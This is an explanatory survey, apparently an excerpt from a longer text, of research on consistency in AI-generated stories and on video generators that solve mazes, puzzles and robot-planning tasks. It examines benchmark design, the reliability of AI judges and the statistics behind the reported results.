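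GlobeBench also supplies a correct history before every prediction. A model running a whole game would have to build on its own replies, mistakes included. Suppose it gets each turn right 95% of the time, and errors on different turns are independent. The chance of 40 correct turns in a row is then

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. Real errors aren't independent, and some are harmless. A wrongly placed chair may never matter again, whereas a door that the model wrongly leaves locked can make the rest of the game impossible.

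## Contradictions in long generated stories

Unlike a text game, a new story has no original to compare it with, so a reader can only check whether later chapters agree with earlier ones. If the heroine has brown eyes in the first chapter, for example, blue eyes in the third would be a contradiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a large test for such contradictions, which several later studies have reused.

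### How ConStory-Bench counts errors

The benchmark has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In one, the manager of a pizza shop in rural Alaska makes a late-night delivery and runs into a bull moose. Some prompts give only a premise, while others add an opening, an outline, or a fixed beginning and end.

A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, looks for five classes of error:

- Facts and details: a character's eyes change colour, or a name or number changes.
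- Timeline and plot: dates conflict, an event has no cause, or the story drops an important thread.
- Characterization: someone forgets a close friend or suddenly loses a skill.
- World-building: a spell breaks the story's own rules of magic, or a city moves.
- Narrative and style: the narration switches from "I" to "she" for no reason.

The judge goes through the story once for each class, picks out suspicious passages and compares them in pairs. To report an error, it must quote both passages and explain the conflict. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

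The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

score = 10,000 × errors / words

A story's score is its number of errors per 10,000 words, so two errors in an 8,000-word story give a score of 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) explains that the official checker records only whether each of 19 subtypes of error occurs in a story, so three characters whose eyes change colour count as one error.

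| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

Many models wrote far less than the prompt asked for. GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5-Reasoning's stories were seven times as long. Dividing errors by story length corrects for most of this difference, but longer stories are still harder to keep consistent, because the end of a 9,000-word story has many more earlier facts to contradict.

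Newer models have since outperformed all of these. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge on 20 stories per model and length. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, made no detected errors in stories that averaged about 4,100 words. That is encouraging, but the 20 stories total only 83,000 words, and a model with a true rate of 0.36 errors per 10,000 words would still have about a 5% chance of making none. When the stories had to reach 12,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano made 0.079 detected errors per 10,000 words and GPT-5 made 0.204, or about two and five errors in total.

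### How reliable the judge is

ConStory-Bench tested its judge on 200 stories that another model wrote with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge reported 622 errors, and 550 of them were deliberate ones, giving a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. It did worst on narrative and style errors, finding 35% of them.

Two professional web novelists found far fewer contradictions. Their recall was 17% according to the paper's text and 14% according to its table. But the team paid them a dollar per story, and they finished all 200 in two days, so this result shows little about what a careful reader would find.

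The precision figure may not hold for the best models. The judge's 72 unmatched reports amount to 0.36 per story, four times the total number of errors per story it reported for GPT-5-Reasoning. Some of the 72 may be real mistakes that nobody planted, and others may be misreadings. The paper's own showcase examples include a likely misreading. A narrator has been hitchhiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for about six years. The judge interpreted the first statement as ten years of hitchhiking, but it gives a starting date of around 1990. The two statements agree if the conversation takes place around 1996.

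Scores from different judges aren't comparable. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with modified instructions. Under the same rule of counting each subtype once, stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single pass scored 5.4, or 48 times GPT-5-Reasoning's score. A newer model from the same company is very unlikely to be that much worse. *MUSE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models it tested.

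### Where the errors occur

Of the five classes of error, facts and timelines together make up between 71% and 89% of the total for the six models in the table. Open-ended prompts tend to produce more errors than prompts that supply part of the story. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.67 when it had only a premise and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening.

The number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

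Contradictions about places appear on average 31% of a story's length away from the original fact, and those about dates 30%. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,800 words. Leading language models can take in far more text than this, so the original fact was usually still in the model's input. These errors therefore usually differ from those of a video model that has lost its earlier frames, because the language model failed to use information it still had.

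Li and colleagues also found that errors occur where the model is less certain. They measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If the model is sure of the next token, *H* is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, *H* is 1. In passages with errors, average entropy was 19% higher than in the whole text for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 12% higher for one with 30 billion.

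They concluded that the model "does not err unknowingly", which goes beyond the evidence. Names, dates and numbers have many plausible values, so entropy may be high there even when the model gets them right. A better test would compare entropy at wrong dates with entropy at correct dates, rather than with entropy across the whole text. The study also covered only two related models. Uncertainty may still help locate possible mistakes with little computation, but it doesn't show that the model recognises a plot hole.

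### The chance of an error-free novel

A low error rate still adds up over a long book. Suppose a model makes detectable errors at a constant rate *r* per 10,000 words, and one error doesn't make another more likely. Take a text of *n* units of 10,000 words and cut it into *k* tiny pieces. Each piece contains an error with probability of about *rn*/*k*, so the chance that all of them are clean is

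(1 − *rn*/*k*)ᵏ ≈ exp(−*rn*)

with the approximation becoming exact as the pieces shrink. For GPT-5-Reasoning, *r* is 0.113. Its chance of writing 10,000 words without a detected error is exp(−0.113), or about 89%. For a 100,000-word novel, it is exp(−1.13), or about 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's chances would be 59% and 0.6%.

These figures count only the errors the judge detected. If the judge finds only 55% of real errors and reports no false ones, GPT-5-Reasoning's true error rate is 0.113/0.55, or about 0.21. Its chances of making no errors then fall to 81% and 13%.

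The assumption of independent errors probably makes the estimates too pessimistic. If errors cluster in a few stories, more stories will have no errors at the same average rate. Assuming a constant error rate may make the estimates too optimistic, however, because a longer book gives the model more facts to contradict.

Asking a judge to read whole novels doesn't settle which effect is larger. When Wan and Chen tried this with an early version of their system, the judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word stories. The longer stories had five times as many words but only two and a half times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen think this is because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. A longer story can therefore get a better score because the judge misses more.

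### Keeping a record of characters and events

Wan and Chen solved this by having the judge look for new contradictions only in about the last 10,000 words, while using everything before them as evidence. They tested this by planting contradictory statements up to 101,000 words apart. The judge reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right class. The planted contradictions were conspicuous, though, and the judge also flagged a quarter of the control pairs, whose statements didn't contradict each other.

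They used this test on their Narrative State Tracking Agent, or NSTAgent, a scaffold that works around an unchanged language model. The model first plans a chapter outline, which then stays fixed. It writes one chapter at a time from the outline and a structured record with three parts:

- For each character, the record holds a current description, including location, goals, relationships, knowledge and possessions. A new description replaces the old one.
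- It lists past events that may matter later and aren't already in the outline.
- It lists promises the story hasn't yet kept, such as an unexplained clue. The model removes each one when a chapter resolves it.

The model doesn't automatically see the earlier chapters, but it can search or reread them. After each chapter, it updates a record of the story. At the end of one 110,700-word story, the record held 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open promises in about 18,500 words.

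The main comparison was with a rolling-summary system, which used the same model and outline but rewrote a free-text summary after every chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words, this time counting every reported instance. The tests used 100 prompts, or 50 at the longest length.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
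| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

From 10,000 to 100,000 words, NSTAgent's error rate rose by 13% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. With the summary, the error rate rose by 29% and 41%, respectively. "Nearly steady" fairly describes NSTAgent over the whole range, although its error rate with DeepSeek rose noticeably before falling again.

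At any steady error rate, the number of errors grows with a story's length, and the chance of having none shrinks exponentially. At 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would contain about 72. The true number is probably lower, since this judge often counts one contradiction under several subtypes.

### What the record contributes

On one interpretation, the coherence comes from the scaffold. In 100,000-word stories, replacing the summary with a structured record cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate by 39%. The model was the same in both cases, so its knowledge of the world can't explain the difference.

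One of the stories concerns a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter. When using the summary, GPT-5.6 Luna first gave Dr. Vale's birth year as 1961. The summary later gave "approximately 1963", which a late chapter turned into 6 February 1963. With NSTAgent, the doctor's birth year was 1969, and the record repeated it at every later update.

The other reading is that the record lets the model use understanding it already has. The model chooses what to record, so it must work out which events could matter later and whether a chapter has really delivered what was set up earlier. The record also helped with more than names and dates. In the 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, violations of causal logic fell from 0.65 to 0.32 per 10,000 words.

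Results from a weaker model support this second reading. With the same scaffold, Qwen3.5-4B made 15.6 errors per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories, more than twice as many as the two larger models. The comparison isn't clean, because the test used only 20 prompts and the small model wrote the outlines. Even so, the scaffold didn't guarantee coherence. Training the small model for this task reduced its error rate to 12.1.

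The model's mistakes can also enter the record. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in a later chapter. The record stored the new name, and every chapter after that used it. The system doesn't automatically check new entries against the earlier text, and GPT-5.6 Luna rarely searched that text on its own.

The two readings are compatible because the record preserves information, but the model still has to select and interpret it. As with added memory in video models, a better score with the record isn't evidence that the model understands more. Comparing models with the same scaffold is fairer, though a difference in scores could still come from writing skill or how well each model follows the scaffold's instructions.

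More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. DOME, an earlier system that stores facts in a knowledge graph, made about 3,500 model calls for each 10,000-word story. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its stories had 16.8 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one pass. DOME ran on only 20 prompts, but the difference is large. In *ConWriter*'s tests, DOME reduced errors in some settings and increased them in others.

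### Consistency and richness

A story in which nothing happens is easy to keep consistent. *When Stories Evolve*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore scores consistency separately from richness (how much the story develops). Their benchmark, WSE-bench, starts from worlds such as a Chinese city in the year 1100 or the opening of *Hamlet*. At each of 20 steps, one of the player's available actions is selected by a fixed schedule, and the model continues the story. The researchers planned 6,048 stories, one for each combination of 12 models, 42 starting points and 12 scaffolds.

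The consistency score depends on when the first contradiction appears in each story. For each step, the researchers estimate the percentage of stories with no contradiction so far, then average those percentages over the 20 steps. If no story has a contradiction through step 10, half have one at step 11, and the other half never do, the score is (10 × 100 + 10 × 50)/20, or 75.

The richness score is

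*R* = 100 √(*QB*)

where *Q* measures how often something new and meaningful happens, and *B* measures how varied these developments are. Both run from 0 to 1. One development per step gives a *Q* of about 0.46, and middling ratings for variety give a *B* of 0.5, so *R* is 48. Because the formula multiplies *Q* and *B*, a story can't get a high score by repeating one kind of event.

No leading model was best at both consistency and richness. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average consistency, at 99.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness, at 68.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the three judges. The judges weren't told which model had written each story, but a model may still give higher scores to writing like its own. The median of the three judges' richness scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 36 stories. On consistency, the judges' majority verdict matched human labels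 85.7% of the time in a sample of 120 stories.

The trade-off also makes a single combined score misleading. Suppose one system scores 90 on consistency and 50 on richness, a second scores 50 and 90, and a third scores 65 on both. Whatever the weights, a weighted average will favour one of the first two, even though the third has the best balance. Chen and colleagues found this pattern. For six combinations of model and scaffold, no other combination scored higher on both measures, but a weighted average could select only two of the six. One of the other four fell short of selection by 0.05 points of richness, well within the sampling error.

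Scaffolds often improved either richness or consistency while worsening the other. Among the six leading models, giving each character its own agent raised richness by 14.6 points and lowered consistency by 2.7. Adding a planner before each step raised richness by 3.4 points and lowered consistency by 5.3.

In WSE-bench, a structured memory had almost no effect on the leading models' consistency (an average change of +0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 2.0). The models always had the complete story in their input, so the memory only repeated what they could already read. The NSTAgent results seem to conflict with this finding, but NSTAgent's record replaced most of the earlier text. This suggests that a record helps mainly by giving the model information it would otherwise lack. That can't be the whole explanation, because NSTAgent also made fewer errors at 10,000 words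 than the same models did when writing in one pass with all their earlier text available.

Short tests miss many contradictions. For the leading models, 56% of the first contradictions that appeared within 20 steps came after step 10. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models completed many more of the planned steps, but neither consistency nor richness rose steadily with size.

WSE-bench's consistency score covers much less than causal consistency. A contradiction counts only when a later claim conflicts with an earlier fact and the story doesn't explain the change. An event with an implausible cause doesn't count unless it conflicts with something already established. The judges agreed on the type of the first contradiction in 637 of the 971 stories that had one. Of those 637 contradictions, the largest group, 275, concerned times and dates, and none of the 637 was a causal conflict.

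## Solving mazes and puzzles by generating video

Researchers can also ask a video generator to solve a problem. They supply a picture of a maze as the first frame and ask for a video in which a red circle moves to the exit. The video has to be coherent, with the walls staying in place, and it also has to show a route that isn't marked in the picture. A model that does this without training on mazes is applying what it learned from other footage to a new task, which would count as some world understanding.

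### Frames as steps of reasoning

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no examples of the task and no extra training.

The idea comes from language models, which often solve problems more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Video frames can serve as similar steps, each changing slightly from the last, so Wiedemer and colleagues call their version "chain-of-frames". They generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged for themselves which succeeded.

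| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred picture | 12 |
| Use a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium | 11 |
| Fill in a simple 4×4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 7 |
| Draw lines between matching colours | 3 |
| Guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success as a sign that the model has the ability. One success in 12 is weak evidence, since it could be luck. The walnut result is also weaker than it looks, because the tool avoided passing through the glass in only one video.

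The study tested mazes more carefully. A program followed the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the exit changed. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. This large gain between two versions of the same system fits the weak form of the claim, although the study didn't measure coherence separately.

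Generating video wasn't always necessary to solve a maze. Google's image generator Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes by drawing the whole route in one picture, but it solved none of the irregular mazes.

### How much ten attempts help

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

For this to equal 78%, *p* has to be about 0.14, so a single Veo 3 video may solve only about one 5×5 maze in seven. The true average must be at least that high, because some mazes are easier than others. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for Veo 2.

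A circle moving at random would very rarely follow a legal route to the exit, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the result. But someone has to pick out the correct video, which is easy for a maze and much harder for a problem whose answer nobody can check.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts avoids the need for a checker, but it only helps if the errors are random. On puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object, Veo 3 did worse than guessing among three options, and a majority vote over ten attempts made its results even worse.

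The wording of the prompt also affects success. When Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts for completing a symmetrical pattern, the success rate on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. They argue that measured performance is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. This is reasonable, but a user who doesn't know the best wording would often get much worse results.

### Training a model on mazes

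In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, VR-Bench. It has regular mazes, irregular mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, open fields with traps, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They compared video models with vision-language models, which gave the route as text.

They also fine-tuned one model of each type on solved mazes. The table shows how often each model reached the goal and, after the slash, how often it followed the shortest route exactly.

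| Model | Output | Regular maze | 3D maze | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | text | 69% / 14% | 1% / 0% | 35% / 24% |
| Sora 2 | video | 75% / 1% | 38% / 0% | 43% / 4% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | video | 75% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| Wan2.2 (5B) | video | 7% / 0% | 32% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Wan2.2 (5B), fine-tuned | video | 76% / 33% | 100% / 65% | 69% / 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), fine-tuned | text | 53% / 13% | 36% / 32% | 38% / 30% |

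Reaching the goal is too easy a standard, because a ball that goes through a wall can still get there. In regular mazes, Sora 2's successful routes were on average about four times as long as the shortest one. Requiring an exact match to one route is probably too strict, since some mazes have several valid routes and a small error in tracking the ball can make a correct video fail. Even so, the untrained video models' near-zero exact-match scores mean that their high success rates are poor evidence of planning.

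Wan and colleagues conclude that reasoning in video works better than reasoning in text. After the same training, the video model reached the goal more often than the text model in all five kinds of maze, but the text model matched the exact route in Sokoban far more often.

Fine-tuning on solutions teaches the task directly, so the higher scores don't show how much the model had learned from ordinary video. Wan and colleagues think the training brought out an ability that was already there. Their tests on new mazes support this only in part:

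- **Size:** A model trained only on easy irregular mazes found the exact route in 83% of easy ones, 67% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones. In 3D mazes, the corresponding figures were 42%, 0% and 4%.
- **Texture:** With new textures, exact matches in 3D mazes fell from 65% to 43% and 50%. In the trap fields, they fell from 39% to 10% and 0%.
- **Type:** No model found the exact route more than 6% of the time in a kind of maze it hadn't trained on.

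The model trained on trap fields reached the goal in 93% of regular mazes, more than the model trained on regular mazes. But it never followed the correct route exactly, and on average it completed only 11% of that route before its first mistake. It seems to have learned to move the object to the goal without learning to keep it in the corridors.

### The route appears early

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) examined how a route takes shape as a video model removes noise. In their main test, an elf must reach a gift without falling into a frozen lake. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 generates each video in 40 denoising steps.

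Models of this type learn from mixtures of a clean video *x*₀ and random noise *ε*,

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε*

where *t* is 1 for pure noise and 0 for the clean video. The network learns to predict *v* = *ε* − *x*₀. Subtracting *tv* from *x*ₜ leaves *x*₀, so the researchers can calculate the model's current estimate of the final video at any step. Suppose a pixel has a true brightness of 0.2, the noise is 0.9 and *t* is 0.8. The mixture is 0.76 and *v* is 0.7, which gives 0.76 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.2. In practice the network's early predictions of *v* are inexact, so the estimated video is blurry, but the elf's route is often visible.

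On 4×4 mazes, the places where movement occurred after only 5 of the 40 denoising steps matched those in the final video with an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Newman and colleagues call this early plan commitment. It doesn't fit well with the idea that each frame is a step of reasoning, because all the frames develop together and most of the route emerged within a few denoising steps. If the model reasons, it seems to do so mainly across those steps, before there are any clear frames to build on.

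Calling the route a plan may also be too generous, because it depends heavily on the random noise the model starts from. With one randomly chosen noise sample, the model produced a correct video 41% of the time on 4×4 mazes and 2% on 10×10 mazes.

Early commitment reduces the computation needed to search for a good video. Generating ten complete videos takes 400 steps. If the researchers stop 72 videos after 5 steps and finish only the most promising one, they can try 73 starting points in the same 400 steps. In the main comparison, they finished two videos. This search raised the share of mazes solved from 87% to 99% on 4×4 grids and from 10% to 20% on 10×10 grids.

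A separate program chose which videos to finish, using the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes. With that information, an ordinary search algorithm could have found the route itself. The experiment therefore shows that the model's samples include more correct routes than a few attempts reveal, but not that the model can identify them.

Route length limited success much more than the number of obstacles did. Even with this selection, the model solved fewer than 10% of mazes that needed 13 steps or more, probably because the video ended too soon. The researchers then joined clips, starting each new one from the previous clip's last valid position. For routes of 10 to 13 steps, success rose from 7% with ordinary sampling to 67% with both selection and joining, using up to three times as much computation. The program helped here too, by discarding invalid moves before the next clip began.

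When a route was too long for one clip, the model sometimes moved the gift next to the elf or added a second elf near the gift. These changes made the ending match the prompt but left the scene inconsistent.

### Mazes and Sudoku under human checks

Automatic judges often miss errors of this kind. In *MMGR*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on mazes from 3×3 to 13×13. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 39% to 52% of the videos, depending on the type and size of maze, while human annotators passed 0% to 20%. The annotators saw the moving square cross a wall in 70% to 100% of the videos they checked, while the judge flagged this error in 16% to 26%.

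The human figures appear to rest on about ten videos per setting, so they are rough. They also conflict less with the earlier 78% than they seem to, because for mazes up to 5×5, annotators passed 10% and 20% of single videos in the two settings, close to the estimate of 14% per attempt. Annotators passed no videos of larger mazes.

Sora 2's videos often looked more like reasoning. According to the judge, the square backtracked or tried several paths in 40% to 78% of them. But the maze itself changed in 45% to 68% of the videos, so a visible search for the exit did not show that the model was keeping track of the problem.

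Veo 3 did worse on Sudoku, and annotators found no correct solution in any of the videos they checked. On easy 4×4 grids, the automatic judge passed 11% of Veo 3's videos and 66% of Nano Banana's still images. Generating many frames gave Veo 3 more chances to change digits that were already correct. But Nano Banana is part of Google's Gemini family and may also benefit from knowledge learned from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating many frames.

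### Logic compared with other kinds of reasoning

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, gave 11 generators a wider range of problems. Each of the 436 cases has a starting picture and a prompt, such as asking what happens when someone pulls away a tablecloth. An AI model answers several questions about the generated video, and a judge checks the answers against a key. The score is

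score = *A*⁰·⁸ × *D*⁰·²

where *A* is the share of correct answers overall and *D* is the average share correct on questions about the order of events and their causes. If *A* is 40% and *D* is 30%, the score is about 38%.

The best model scored 55.0 on general knowledge of the world, 47.6 on charts and other explicit information, 44.7 on human behaviour and 31.7 on logic. Nine of the 11 models scored lowest on logic.

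Difficulty with drawing may explain some of this. The logic cases include writing out the solution to an equation, which a video model can fail because it can't draw legible symbols. In the detailed results, the best score for quantitative maths was 28.7, compared with 50.6 for laboratory experiments, where the model mostly has to show objects changing. Scores on Sudoku and written maths may therefore underestimate what a model can work out in a more natural scene.

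### Help from the prompt

A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, as with Sora, so the language model may supply the solution. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the two models as one system and acknowledged that the language model probably solved their example Sudoku, which had only three missing numbers.

The rewriter is a weaker explanation for the maze results. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the robot task or the symmetry puzzles from the pictures alone. The rewriter would also have to describe a whole route accurately enough for the video model to draw it.

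Results on maths problems are more open to doubt. Cai and colleagues report that videos gave the correct final answer 74% of the time but showed correct intermediate steps only 12% of the time. They attribute the gap to memorised answers, but a prompt rewriter that put the answer into the prompt could produce the same pattern.

When Wu and colleagues used prompts that described how the scene should change, Sora 2's share of correct answers rose from 35% to 45%, and the open models gained 10 to 15 percentage points. But Sora 2 still got more than half of the answers wrong, so describing the change often wasn't enough for the model to show it correctly.

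### Whether the highest-rated models reason best

Fifteen annotators rated videos from the models tested on WorldReasonBench for reasoning, consistency and appearance. Wu and colleagues combined these ratings into a ranking and found that its rank correlation with the reasoning scores was 0.955 across 11 entries, two of which were Sora 2 at different video lengths. The models that people rate best therefore appear to reason best.

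Part of that agreement is built in, because reasoning makes up 40% of the human rating. Much of the rest comes from the gap between commercial and open models, since every commercial entry ranked above every open one on both measures. Within each group, the correlation falls to about 0.8. With only five or six entries per group, chance could plausibly produce a correlation that high.

An AI judge rated the videos' looks separately, so these ratings can be compared with the reasoning scores without the built-in overlap. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation is 0.82 for general knowledge and 0.88 for human behaviour. Among the five commercial models alone, the correlations are 0.30 and −0.10. These figures are very uncertain, but they give little reason to choose between leading models by how good their videos look. On general knowledge, Sora 2 had the lowest rating for looks of the five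 and the second-highest reasoning score.

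## Planning robot actions with generated video

A robot that plans with generated video acts on what the video shows, and its plan fails if the real world turns out differently. Maze videos aren't tested this way, because they can show a correct route without anyone having to follow it. Testing generated video through robot planning is also necessary to address LeCun's objection to generating pixels.

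To help a robot choose between actions, a generated video has to show what each action would lead to. Suppose a robot must turn left or right to find the kitchen, and the model generates the same hallway for both turns. Both videos are coherent, but they give the robot no reason to choose one turn over the other. For this reason, *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count a generator as a world model just because its videos look plausible.

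### How the planning loop works

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, built a platform on which different video models can advise the same simulated robot. It is a closed-loop test, meaning that the result of each action feeds into the next decision. In the navigation task, the robot gets a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to reach that spot. The loop works like this:

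1. The robot's camera takes a picture of the surroundings.
2. A policy, which is a program that chooses actions, proposes several short plans, such as "forward, forward, left". In the main tests, the policy is a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters.
3. Software translates each plan into an input that the video model accepts, such as a sentence, a camera path or a list of commands.
4. The video model generates what the robot would see under each plan.
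5. A second program scores each plan using its video.
6. The robot carries out the first part of the best plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

In symbols, the robot picks the plan

*m*\* = arg max *S*(*A*ₘ, *V*ₘ; *o*, *g*)

where *A*ₘ is plan number *m*, *V*ₘ is its generated video, *o* is the current view, *g* is the goal and *S* is the score. If three plans score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the robot starts on the second. If that video showed an open door where there is really a wall, the next camera picture gives the robot a chance to change its mind. The video therefore only has to be right for a few steps at a time.

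### Where video improves the robot's choices

The table shows how well the robot performed with the vision-language model alone and with the best video model added. Zhang's team used some video models as released and trained others further on footage that pairs actions with their results.

| Task | No video model | Best without extra training | Best with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.27% | 64.79% | 62.61% |
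| Navigate to a photographed spot | 35.42% | 43.05% | 46.53% |
| Explore and answer a question (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Manipulate objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

All 16 image and video generators tested in navigation raised the success rate. The best one in the main comparison added 16 successes in 144 attempts. In a separate test, a model given an ordinary front view instead of a panorama reached a success rate of 48.61%.

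The gain in manipulation is much less convincing. The test had four tasks with 50 attempts each, so two percentage points amount to four extra successes in 200, which could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact is harder to predict than a change of view. When a robot moves through a building, only the view changes, but when it grasps a cup, the model has to predict where the fingers touch and whether the cup slips. Tests of generated physics have found many errors of this kind.

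The video models helped weak policies far more. A simple rule-based policy reached the photographed spot in 2.08% of attempts, and adding a video model raised this to 22.92%. In manipulation, adding a video model raised a specialised policy's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, about the level of the vision-language model alone. Some of this gain may come from the program that scores the videos, because it adds a second check on the robot's plans. Scoring the same plans without video would show how much the video itself contributes.

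### Controllability compared with visual quality

Zhang and colleagues also asked which property of a video model best predicts the robot's success. They measured visual quality with two programs trained to match human taste. They measured controllability, or how closely a video follows the actions it was given, by comparing each generated view with what the robot would really have seen after the same action. In the object recognition task, more controllable models led to more success, but higher visual quality often did not.

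This measure of controllability tests whether the generated view matches the real one, not only whether the camera moves as instructed. If the robot turns left and the model turns the camera correctly but generates the wrong sofa, the score drops. The result is better read as showing that accurate predictions of an action's effect help more than attractive ones. This reading is less surprising but more relevant to world understanding.

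Extra training on actions raised both controllability and success. With Wan2.1, for example, navigation success rose from 38.19% to 45.14%. But better control may not explain the whole gain, because the same training also taught the model what the simulator's buildings look like, even though the test used different ones. However, Runway's Gen4 achieved the highest success rate in recognition, 64.79%, with text prompts and no extra training, so a video model can evidently be useful without fine control.

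*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of future frames affects a robot's success. It used an action decoder, a program that takes in future frames and works out the movements the robot should make. On a task that involved adjusting a bottle, the robot succeeded 66% of the time when the decoder received the true future frames, 33% when it received the same frames in random order, and 32% when it received none. The shuffled frames were just as sharp, so picture quality can't explain the drop. The decoder had probably never seen shuffled frames in training, which may have made the drop larger, and this was only one task. Still, the result shows that good individual frames didn't help this robot unless they came in the right order.

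### The three correlations in WorldArena

The first version of this benchmark, *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared a combined video score with several practical uses. It tested 14 models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The score averages 16 measures, including sharpness, motion, object consistency, physical plausibility and whether the robot arm follows the correct path.

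The team tested six of the models as sources of training data and as planners. For the first test, each model generated 25 examples of a task, and the team trained a robot policy on them. For the second, the team gave each model a first frame and an instruction, decoded the generated video into robot actions and ran those actions in the simulator.

A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation *r* is to transform it into

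*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. For planning, *r* is 0.360 and *n* is 6, so *z* is 0.377 and its standard error is 0.577. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.755 to 1.508, and transforming this back into correlations gives −0.64 to 0.91.

| What the combined score was compared with | Correlation | Models | 95% interval |
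|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.825 | 14 at most | 0.52 to 0.94 (for 14) |
| Usefulness as training data | 0.600 | 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| Success in planning | 0.360 | 6 | −0.64 to 0.91 |

Shang and colleagues describe the link with planning as weak, but the data are also consistent with a strong link or none at all. A true correlation of 0.9 would fit the results about as well as one of −0.6. Distinguishing a measured correlation of 0.36 from zero would take about 30 models. The intervals also overlap too much to firmly establish that the score tracks human opinion better than it tracks planning.

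The six planners were also hard to rank because all of them did badly. Averaged over two tasks, their success rates ran from 10.5% to 20.5%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary robot policy trained on real data. When success rates are this close, a few lucky attempts can change the ranking.

A combined score can also hide what matters for planning. Among the same six models, the consistency of objects correlates at about 0.58 with average planning success, while the accuracy of the arm's path correlates at only about 0.16. If following the action were decisive, one would expect the arm's path to have the stronger correlation, but with six models neither figure means much. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProWorld* that lowering a video's frame rate can greatly raise the motion scores within the combined score without making the video any better, so they left the combined score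 out of their results.

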